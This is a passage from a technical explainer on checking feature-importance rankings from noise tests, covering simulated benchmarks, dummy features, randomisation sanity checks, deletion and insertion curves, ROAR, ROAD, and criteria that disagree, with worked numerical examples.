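Some benchmarks deliberately judge a ranking against the data rather than against what the model uses. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses 40,000 images that each combine a small geometric shape with background noise. In one version the noise is smooth, so a network can use the background to cancel the noise inside the shape, as the clinic's model uses age to correct blood pressure. The benchmark counts only the shape's pixels as important, so a noise test would score worse for correctly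 showing that the network uses the background.

*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that simulated data provide a trustworthy answer only when paired with a handcrafted model, because many different models can fit the same data. With a handcrafted model, the correct scores are known exactly. For f = 2x1 + x2 at σ = 1, they are 4 and 1, so a program that doesn't return approximately those scores has a bug. However, a handcrafted formula can't show how the method performs on quirks that a model picks up in training, such as the large coefficient on x2 − x3 that produced an artefact in the previous section.

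### Olden's simulation and its successors in ecology

Olden and colleagues rejected Gevrey's comparison on the trout data because nobody knew the variables' true importance. Such a comparison can show that methods disagree, but not which is accurate. Olden's group instead generated data in which they set the numerical relationships between the variables, applied the methods to neural networks, and measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one.

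*Connection weights* did best, with an average similarity of 0.92, and consistently ranked all the important variables in the right order. The other methods, including the ecologists' noise test, Perturb, scored between 0.28 and 0.74 and identified only the first few important variables or none. Garson's algorithm, then the most popular method in ecology, came last.

This is poor evidence for the noise test, and the networks can't be the only problem. If the methods were explaining the same networks, a similarity of 0.92 means those networks had learned most of the right order, and the other methods failed to recover it.

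The connection weights method can also give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. The method multiplies the weight from an input to each hidden unit by the weight from that unit to the output, then adds up the products. Suppose a network computes |x| with two hidden units, one active when x is positive and the other when x is negative. The input weights are 1 and −1 and the output weights are both 1, so the method gives x a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Adding small noise with standard deviation σ to x gives it a score of about σ².

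Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, found a case where connection weights fail. They trained a network with eight hidden units on 500 rows with ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The target was

10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 − 0.5)² + 10x4 + 5x5

plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. Connection weights ranked x10, which isn't in the formula, above x2, which is. Garson's algorithm ranked x8 above x5.

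The network's accuracy shows that the mistake about x2 came from the method. The network explained 94 per cent of the target's variance in cross-validation. Random error limits any model to about 96 per cent, and a model without x2 could reach only about 70, so the network must have relied on x2. It can have responded only slightly to x10, because a very accurate model can't depart far from the formula when features are independent.

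Greenwell and colleagues' method measures how much the average prediction varies as one feature changes. It ranked all five relevant features first in one simulation, but a method that does best in one simulation can fail in another. For example, if f = x1·x2 and the features are independent and centred on zero, the average prediction is zero at every value of x1, so their method would give x1 a score of zero.

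Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, tested a method more similar to the noise test, which randomises one input at a time. It ranked the inputs correctly in every simulated dataset, across linear, nonlinear and correlated relationships, and did at least as well as connection weights. Disturbing one input at a time therefore doesn't alone explain Perturb's poor result, which may have come from its noise level or its instability.

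### ChaosMining: relevant features among irrelevant ones

In *ChaosMining*, Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) hid predictive features among irrelevant ones in three kinds of data. The formula data typically had 100 irrelevant columns beside a few that determined the target. For the image data, they pasted a 32-by-32-pixel picture into a 224-by-224-pixel background and trained networks to classify the picture. The background was either Gaussian noise or a photograph of flowers, and the picture was either always in the centre or placed at random. The audio data had ten channels, with a spoken command in one and noise or rainforest recordings in the others.

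They compared the plain gradient with three other attribution methods. The closest to a noise test was *feature ablation*, which sets features to zero and measures the change in output. On the formula data, the gradient found the largest share of the planted features. For images, Shi and colleagues took as many top-ranked pixels as the small picture contains, drew the smallest rectangle around them, and divided its overlap with the picture by the total area that the two cover. Here are some of the results:

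| Network | Background and position | Accuracy (%) | Gradient | Ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Noise, fixed | 83.2 | 0.656 | 0.682 |
| ResNet-50 | Noise, random | 82.1 | 0.681 | 0.334 |
| ResNet-50 | Flowers, fixed | 87.7 | 0.762 | 0.863 |
| ResNet-50 | Flowers, random | 85.1 | 0.675 | 0.417 |
| ViT-B/16 | Noise, fixed | 48.1 | 0.085 | 0.369 |
| ViT-B/16 | Flowers, fixed | 52.5 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
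| AlexNet | Noise, fixed | 10.0 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

AlexNet never learned the task, and its score is about what a rectangle around the whole image would get. Shi and colleagues conclude that every method's success is closely tied to the model's accuracy. This is what we should expect of a faithful method, since a model that hasn't learned to use the planted picture doesn't depend on it.

Accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 is almost as accurate against noise as against flowers, yet the gradient's score differs eightfold between the two. The rectangle may be part of the reason, since one stray pixel can enlarge it. If 1,023 of the 1,024 top pixels lie inside a centred picture and one lies in a corner of the image, the share found is 99.9 per cent, but the rectangle grows to 128 by 128 pixels and the score falls to 0.06.

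The picture's position may favour ablation in a similar way. Ablation blanks out patches instead of single pixels, and its score on ResNet-50 halves when the picture's position varies. If the patches were 32 pixels wide, a centred picture would exactly fill one, while a randomly placed picture would usually overlap four. Shi and colleagues also note that most of their tasks place the signal in one isolated region or channel, so the benchmark does little to test features that matter only in combination.

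### Measuring the truth on the trained model

An experimenter can close the gap between data and model by measuring the true importance on the trained model itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this with silhouettes of artificial birds, which have six parts, such as a beak and wings. They remove one part and record the change in the network's output. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing one doesn't produce an unfamiliar image, as it normally would. They also use a table with three features and sequences of numbers made from the birds' outlines.

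An attribution method's score is the total overlap between the true and estimated shares of importance, so a perfect score is 1. No method did well on all three datasets. The best score was 0.38 on silhouettes and 0.52 on sequences. On the table, the plain gradient scored highest at 0.98, and the next-best method scored 0.78.

The gradient's result is near-perfect largely because of how true importance is defined. Each feature in the table takes the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and its true importance is the change in output when its value falls by one step. The step is so small that this change is almost exactly proportional to the slope, which is what the gradient measures. Several other methods compare each row with a row of zeros, which is a much larger change and can give a different ranking.

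A noise test would have a similar advantage in such a benchmark if its noise were about as large as the change used to define the known answer. A high score would then mainly show that two ways of disturbing the same feature give similar results.

### Dummy features as a threshold

An analyst can create a known answer in real data by adding columns of random numbers before training. These *dummy features* have nothing to do with the target, so their noise scores show how high a useless column can score. A real feature that scores no higher than the dummies has not been shown to matter.

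The threshold is useful because training rarely gives a useless column a weight of exactly zero. If a linear model is trained on 100 rows and has a typical error of 2, a dummy's weight will typically be about 2/√100 = 0.2 in either direction. At σ = 1, its average noise score is 0.2² = 0.04. A score of 0.03 for a real feature is therefore no evidence that the feature is relevant, however precisely the analyst measured the score.

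Several dummies are better than one. If a useless real feature has the same distribution as 19 dummies, all 20 columns are equally likely to score highest, so the real one outscores every dummy one time in 20. In a table with 30 useless features, an average of 1.5 would still outscore every dummy. Using more dummies lowers this average but gives the model more irrelevant columns to overfit.

The dummies should also resemble the features they stand in for. Ayad and colleagues warn that tree-based scores often exaggerate the importance of continuous features, so a yes-or-no feature compared with a continuous dummy would have to beat an inflated score. A shuffled copy of the real column has the right distribution but loses the column's correlations with other features, so it wouldn't reveal an artefact like the one from x2 − x3. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance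 Measures* (2025) uses a harder test, in which the irrelevant features are correlated with the relevant ones. The target is X0 + 2X1 − X4² + X7X8, each of the ten features has a correlation of 0.6 with the next, and the five features outside the formula should score zero.

Falling below the threshold doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, as the duplicated features showed.

For language models, the dummy can be a sentence. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) inserts plausible but irrelevant sentences into prompts, keeps only the cases where the sentence has no effect on the output, and checks that the sentence's attribution is close to zero. The filtering matters because a model may respond to a sentence that a person would ignore. But it also makes the test easier for any method that removes text and checks how the output changes, because the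 researchers have discarded the cases where the sentence changed the output.

### Randomising the model

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map of important pixels describes what a network has learned, the map should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working towards the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared the resulting maps with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

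Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients in a late layer, passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even after the whole network was randomized. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained network.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost at once.

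Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights but object to using the check to rank methods. One of their reasons is that random scores do extremely well on it, because a program that ignores the network and draws a new random map each time produces maps that don't resemble one another. Noisy methods therefore have an advantage over smooth ones.

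Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after layers are randomised. If the lower layers pass on nothing from a patch of lake, replacing the upper layers cannot make the output depend on it, so the patch should score zero before and after. In networks with *skip connections*, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may leave even the outputs much as they were. Guided Backpropagation fails the check, but it clearly beat plain gradients when Binder's group covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output.

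*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that results also depend on how the experimenter draws the random weights. Researchers still use the check, and sometimes treat it as stronger evidence than it can be. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps change after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but Binder's random maps would change too.

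A noise score based on accuracy passes almost automatically. Take the classifier sign(2x1 + x2), which is always right, and suppose that randomisation changes it to sign(−x1 + 2x2). With independent standard normal features, the new classifier is right half the time, which is chance. At σ = 1:

| Measure | Original: x1, x2 | Randomised: x1, x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in accuracy (points) | 23, 13 | 0, 0 |
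| Answers changed (%) | 23, 13 | 13, 23 |

Noise still changes the randomised classifier's answers, but it corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. Accuracy therefore doesn't drop, and the scores fall to zero whether or not the original ranking was correct. Scoring inputs by the number of changed answers makes the check slightly more informative, because those scores reverse along with the weights.

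The score passes the shuffled-label test for the same reason, but only on held-out rows. A network that has memorised random labels is almost perfectly accurate on the training rows, so adding noise to a feature can lower that accuracy and give the feature a high score even though it carries no information about the target.

### Agreement with experts and object outlines

Many studies check whether a map highlights the object in a photograph, or whether the top features are the ones a specialist would name. This measures *plausibility*, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to people, rather than faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computes.

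A model may rely on evidence outside the object it is identifying, so a map that matches the object's location may not show what the model used. This also limits what the bounding-box results for the information bottleneck method can show. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears in the photographs only against trees. Suppose a network takes 60 per cent of its evidence from the trees. A faithful map would put only 40 per cent of its importance on the bird and score poorly against the bird's outline, while a map that always highlighted the bird would score perfectly. Adebayo's edge detector shows the problem even more clearly, because its outlines can look like sensible explanations even though it uses no network.

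Object outlines are a fairer standard when the background doesn't help identify the object. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes are unrelated to the shapes, so a network that classifies the shapes accurately must be using them, and a map that highlights the scenery is very likely wrong. But the network may need only one corner of a triangle, so a faithful map could leave the rest blank.

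Expert opinion has a similarly limited use for tabular data. A biologist who is surprised by the low scores of aspartate and glutamate in Laveglia's study has good reason to look for duplicated features or a fault in the test. But that surprise doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, because the network may work differently from other programs.

### From simulated cases to real models

An analyst usually learns more from a method's failure on simulated data than from its success. If a method can't rank five independent features in a network that has learned them well, an analyst has little reason to trust it with 500 interdependent ones. A success is evidence about the real problem only to the extent that the simulation resembles it. For instance, Hooker and Mentch's simulation in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) would not have revealed the problem with shuffling if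 they had tested only linear models.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise treat synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications, since controlled data may lack the complexity of real data. Analysts can make the test more realistic by simulating only the target. The clinic, for example, could keep its patients' actual ages, blood pressures and exposures, compute an artificial severity from a chosen formula, and train the same kind of model to predict it. The features then keep their real correlations, extreme values and duplicates, but the formula is known. The analyst should try several formulas, including some with curves and products, because the true relationship might take any of these forms. The analyst should also check that each model predicts its artificial target well before blaming the noise test for a wrong ranking.

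## Checking a ranking by deleting inputs and by retraining

Simulated targets show whether the noise test can find the right features, but an analyst also needs to check the ranking it gave for a real model. If that ranking is right, removing the features at the top should damage the model more than removing those at the bottom. A *deletion curve* measures this:

1. Remove the top-ranked feature from every held-out row, for example by setting it to its mean, and record the model's performance.
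2. Remove the next feature as well, and continue down the ranking until nothing is left.
3. Restore all the features and start again from the bottom of the ranking.
4. Average the points on each curve, as a measure of the area under it, and subtract the top-first average from the bottom-first one.

Suppose a linear model predicts its target perfectly from four independent features, which account for 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of the target's variance. The table shows the percentage of variance that the model still explains after each removal.

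| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most relevant first | 100 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| Least relevant first | 100 | 95 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 65 |
| Random order, on average | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

The gap between the averages is 30 points. Swapping the top two features in the ranking would give averages of 39 and 61, a gap of 22. Random rankings have a gap of zero on average, and the reversed ranking has a gap of −30.

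In this model the contributions add up, so either curve determines the other. When features duplicate each other or act together, the two curves can give conflicting results. In an overview of evaluation metrics, the German research centre DFKI links top-first deletion to whether the highlighted features are necessary and bottom-first deletion to whether they are sufficient. Some researchers instead start from a blank input and add features, highest-ranked first. In this example, the *insertion curve* would be 0, 50, 80, 95 and 100, which is the bottom-first deletion curve in reverse.

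Deletion curves for colour photographs go back to Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, who extended an earlier test that flipped black-and-white pixels. They divided each photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the 100 top-ranked regions, one after another, with random values. This altered 15.7 per cent of the image. At each step they recorded f, the network's score for the category it had originally predicted. Their measure is the area over the top-first curve,

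AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ [f(x₀) − f(x_k)], summed from k = 0 to L and averaged over images,

where x_k is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements. In the four-feature example it would be 65.

Samek's group used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the random replacements ten times. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three. On one collection, which the network had not been trained on, gradient maps did worse than a random order. The group suspects that the network's gradients were unreliable there.

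### When noise tests noise

Samek and colleagues had helped to develop relevance propagation, so they addressed the concern that the test might favour it. They argued that it did not, because the rule that produces the maps does not involve replacing pixels. An analyst who ranks features by adding noise and then "removes" them by adding noise again cannot make this argument.

The first point on such a curve is the top feature's noise score. In a linear model under squared error, the scores add up, so sorting by noise score gives the steepest possible curve whether or not the scores measure relevance well. The worthless feature with a weight of 2, from the discussion of shuffling, would look relevant in both the ranking and the curve, although setting it to its mean would reveal the mistake.

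At least one published metric, PGI, can be circular in this way. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes PGI as adding Gaussian noise to the top-ranked features and averaging the size of the change in the prediction. It may be a fair test of a ranking made some other way, but using it to check a noise ranking nearly repeats the same experiment.

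Changing how the inputs are corrupted doesn't always help. In the earlier model f = x1 + 10(x2 − x3)², where x3 always equals x2 and the target is x1, the noise test at σ = 1 ranks x2 and x3 above x1. The table shows the loss for four tests that remove the features in that order.

| How the test removes features | x2 removed | x2 and x3 removed | All removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add noise, σ = 1 | 300 | 1,200 | 1,201 |
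| Set to the mean | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy from a row that matches on the remaining features | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Delete the columns and retrain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding noise appears to confirm the ranking. Setting x2 to its mean reproduces the artefact, which becomes visible only at the next step, when removing x3 as well lowers the loss again. This rise and fall in the loss suggests that removing x2 broke a relation between features that the model relied on. The last two tests keep that relation intact, and they provide no evidence that x2 or x3 matters.

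Fresh noise draws protect only against luck in the sampling. Testing another noise level can reveal that the ranking depends on σ, as it would here at σ = 0.01. Shuffling a column or setting it to its mean protects against effects of the wider spread that noise gives it, such as the high score of x1 in the model x1² + 2x2. Protecting against artefacts requires replacements that fit the remaining features, or a model trained on corrupted inputs. Brocki and Chung's paired curves can bound the artefacts in an ordinary deletion test, but only under the assumptions already described.

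### ROAR: delete, then retrain

The best-known retraining test is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it for image networks. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker who wrote with Mentch.) The test works as follows:

1. Train a network and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
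2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels.
5. Compare the results with those of a random ranking and of a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

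A better ranking should produce a larger fall in accuracy. Retraining adds images with flat patches of average colour to the model's training data, so the fall should reflect the missing information and not the effect of testing the model on a kind of image it wasn't trained on.

When 90 per cent of ImageNet pixels were removed at random, the original ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained network reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so the original network's accuracy alone would greatly overstate how much the deletion had destroyed.

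The networks retrained with 90 per cent of the pixels removed in ranked order had the following accuracies, in per cent. A lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food101 | Birdsnap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
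| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The three basic methods and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking on every dataset. With ordinary SmoothGrad, accuracy was still 83.1 per cent on Food101 and 65.0 per cent on Birdsnap, almost as high as with whole images. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares the gradients from many noisy copies before averaging them, did far better than a random ranking. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, did about as well.

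Calling the basic methods "worse than chance" overstates the evidence. Hooker and colleagues also trained networks on only a tenth of the pixels. With the gradient ranking on ImageNet, accuracy was 67.6 per cent for the top tenth, 66.8 for the bottom tenth and 63.6 for a random tenth, so both ends of the ranking were more informative than a random sample. This is possibly because the ranking kept the signs of the gradients, which puts strongly negative pixels at the bottom even though the network may respond to them just as strongly. When Hooker's group ranked pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, the basic methods did slightly better than chance.

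The shape of the deleted area probably matters too. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. A network can often infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole object. Random deletion also scatters the pixels, so methods that remove compact patches can beat it easily. A fairer comparison would delete pixels using a map from another photograph, a control that Brocki and Chung used.

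### The new model is not the old one

ROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining data, whereas a noise ranking describes what the old model does. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that retraining is still the better guide. To show this, they made a dataset with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and tested a ranking that put the other twelve first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

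In that example, part of the fall without retraining reflected the original model's real dependence on the twelve uninformative features. All 16 features contain a shared disturbance much larger than the signal, and a least-squares model can use the twelve uninformative features to cancel the disturbance in the other four, just as the clinic's model uses age to correct blood pressure. The retrained model did not need the twelve because it could cancel the disturbance using the four informative features alone.

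The conflict is greater when one feature duplicates another. Suppose the model and the target are both x1 + 0.5x3, and the model ignores x2, an exact copy of x1. The correct order for this model is x1, x3, x2. The table gives the loss after each removal, first for the original model with removed features set to their means, and then for a new model trained without them.

| Order of removal | Original model | Total | Retrained model | Total |
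| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 1.25, 1.25 | 3.5 | 0, 0.25, 1.25 | 1.5 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0.25, 1.25, 1.25 | 2.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 1.25 | 1.75 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 0, 1, 1.25 | 2.25 | 0, 1, 1.25 | 2.25 |

A higher total means a better ranking, so the retraining check ranks the three orders exactly backwards. It gives the highest total to the order that starts with a feature the model never uses.

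Hooker and colleagues suggest testing at several levels of deletion, because a sudden drop in performance can reveal that the last of a set of duplicates has been deleted. The retrained losses do jump from 0.25 to 1.25 when x2 is deleted after x1, but the jump doesn't show which copy the original model used. For models that select features, they also suggest masking everything the model ignores before retraining. With x2 masked from the start, the correct order gives losses of 1 and 1.25, and the order starting with x3 gives 0.25 and 1.25, so the correct order scores better. However, a neural network is more likely to give x2 a tiny weight than to ignore it completely, and it is then unclear whether x2 should be masked.

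A fall in accuracy after retraining is still good evidence about the original model. If no model can match the original's accuracy without a set of features, the original must have used at least one of them. This assumes that retraining worked as well as the original training. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original model may have ignored the features, or it may have used them even though other features could have replaced them.

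### Information in the shape of the gaps

Retraining has another weakness when each image has its own ranking, because the pattern of deleted pixels can reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so the test deletes it. The retrained network can then use the location of the gap to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

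Let C be the category, M the *mask* (the pattern of deleted pixels) and x′ the image after the test has filled in the gaps. Rong and colleagues split the information that x′ carries about the category into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask itself. The last is the information the mask would still add once x′ is known. If every gap has the same recognisable colour, the mask is visible in x′, so the last term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

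To measure how large this leak can be, Rong's group trained networks on the masks alone. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the best of these networks reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, using masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients. A network given the full images reached about 85 per cent. A similar leak may explain why networks in the ROAR experiment performed almost normally without the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest.

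The leak doesn't affect a ranking that covers a whole dataset, such as the clinic's. Removing blood pressure from every row leaves the same gap for every patient, so a model can't use the gap to predict who is ill. The leak does affect rankings made separately for each input, including Noiser's scores for tokens and the information bottleneck maps.

Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to recognise by estimating each missing pixel from its eight neighbours. The four pixels beside, above or below it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four at the corners each have a weight of 1/12. If the closer four average 0.6 and the corner four average 0.3, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where missing pixels touch, ROAD solves a system of linear equations to find all their values at once. It then adds a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a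 network can't detect the exact averages.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 using different versions of the test, then used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed.

| Versions compared | Gaps in a fixed colour | Gaps estimated from neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top-first and bottom-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Top-first and bottom-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
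| With and without retraining, top-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, bottom-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When deleted pixels were filled with a fixed colour, a method's ranking depended almost entirely on the version of the test. With retraining, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients was the worst of four related methods in top-first deletion and the best in bottom-first deletion. When ROAD filled in the deleted pixels, the same method was the best in both. Retraining now made little difference, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

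Agreement between versions doesn't prove that either is right, and ROAD has the same problem with duplicates as retraining. If the test estimates x1 from its exact copy x2, the estimate is perfect and the original model's output doesn't change. Apart from the small added noise, this replacement gives the same losses as the retrained model in the table of three orders. ROAD runs the original model, but it estimates the missing features from the remaining ones, so it mostly measures whether the remaining features can replace the missing information.

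### Criteria that prefer different rankings

Deletion and insertion curves are two of many faithfulness criteria, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that studies on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues showed that such conflicts can arise even when the data is clean and the experiments are well run. They built a model with four features and an output of 20 for one input. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one is removed. They then compared three explanations using three published criteria.

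| Scores given to the four features | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Fall when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

*Infidelity* is the average squared difference between a feature's score and the drop in output from removing only that feature. A different explanation scores best on each criterion, and all three calculations are exact.

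The first explanation lists what happens when each feature is disturbed alone, which is how the noise test works. It scores perfectly on the criterion that checks single features but worst of the three on both criteria that check pairs. A poor deletion curve therefore doesn't prove that the noise scores are wrong, because they may be accurate for single features and still fail to predict what happens when several are deleted at once.

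Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying which claim about the model it must be faithful to. A list of top features might mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. Changing one factor at a time would therefore be a more useful test for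 an applicant looking for an error in the record.

A good result on one criterion therefore supports only the claim that the criterion tests. The evidence is weaker if the researchers tried several criteria and reported the most favourable result. They can avoid this problem by stating the claim and choosing the criterion before running the test. Shanklin's framework covers only tests that leave the model fixed, so it does not cover ROAR.

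### Explanations trained to score well

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel trained explanations directly on the curves in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (October 2026). Their method, Ra-NEM, adds a second network that reads the tested network's internal activations and ranks the pixels. During training, the method keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or Gaussian noise. The ranking network learns to keep the tested network's probability for its original category as high as possible.

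The researchers scored each method by the area under its insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 across four image networks. The next-best method tested on all four averaged 0.423, and the information bottleneck method, which they ran on only three, averaged 0.455. Ra-NEM scored highest on three of the networks but ranked fifth on VGG16.

Optimising the curves is a sensible way to build an explanation if they measure something worthwhile. But the score is then no longer independent evidence that the explanation is good, because it mainly shows that the training worked. Møller and colleagues varied the corruption on one network, where Ra-NEM scored 0.429 with noise, 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur, ahead of both rivals each time. Its training had included all three corruptions, however, so none was a new test. Their other measures are more independent.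 Ra-NEM's maps changed least under small changes to the image, and they barely resembled maps made after randomising the tested network's weights.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) examine how misleading an optimised score can be. They searched for maps with the largest possible area under the insertion curve. On ResNet-50, these maps scored 0.849, while the best existing method scored 0.566. They then tested whether the network was recognising the partly restored images in its usual way. For each photograph, they found a set of internal components whose removal halved the network's confidence in its original answer. They switched off the same components during the insertion test and measured how much of the score remained.

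On ResNet-50, 38 to 46 per cent of the score survived with ordinary explanation methods, compared with 82 per cent with the optimised maps. The search had found combinations of pixels that produced the right category largely without the components that normally supported it. When started from an all-black image, the same search could make convolutional networks output a chosen category in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. The optimised maps also had worse deletion scores than the other methods on ResNet-50, so reporting both curves would have raised suspicion. That safeguard is weaker for Ra-NEM, whose training covers both. Zhang and McMillan suggest that filling the gaps as ROAD does might limit the problem, but they haven't tested this.

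They partly fixed this by blocking changes that moved the network's internal activations away from their values for the intact photograph. The insertion score on ResNet-50 then fell to between 0.56 and 0.63, and the share that remained after the switching-off returned to the normal range. Much of the extra score had come from this unusual route through the network.

A plain noise test has no such training, but an analyst can create a mild version of the problem when choosing σ. If the analyst tries ten values and keeps the one with the best deletion curve, that value may have scored best partly because of artefacts in the deletion test. The analyst can avoid this by fixing σ beforehand, for example from the known measurement error, or by choosing it on one set of rows and testing it on another with a different corruption.

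### Which check answers which question

| Question about a noise ranking | Suitable check |
| --- | --- |
| Would another run give the same order? | Repeat the noise test with fresh draws and new rows |
| Do the scores predict the effect of removing several features together? | Top-first and bottom-first deletion curves on the original model, with a corruption other than noise |
| Does the order depend on unfamiliar inputs? | Deletion with replacements that fit the remaining features, as in ROAD |
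| Could a new model do without the top features? | Retraining, compared with random rankings |
| Do the top features supply enough information on their own? | An insertion curve, or retraining on those features alone |

In the clinic, the noise method ranks blood pressure first, then age, then exposure, and the two checks give different results when inputs are removed in that order. Setting blood pressure to its mean raises the existing model's loss from 0 to 169. Removing age as well lowers the loss to 25, the same as always guessing the average severity, because the model uses the two features as a pair. If the clinic retrains after each removal, the loss is 16 without blood pressure and still 16 after age is removed too, since the new models predict severity from exposure. A nurse deciding which readings to double-check for the current model should rely on the noise scores and the losses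 without retraining. The losses after retraining are what a manager needs before deciding to stop measuring blood pressure.
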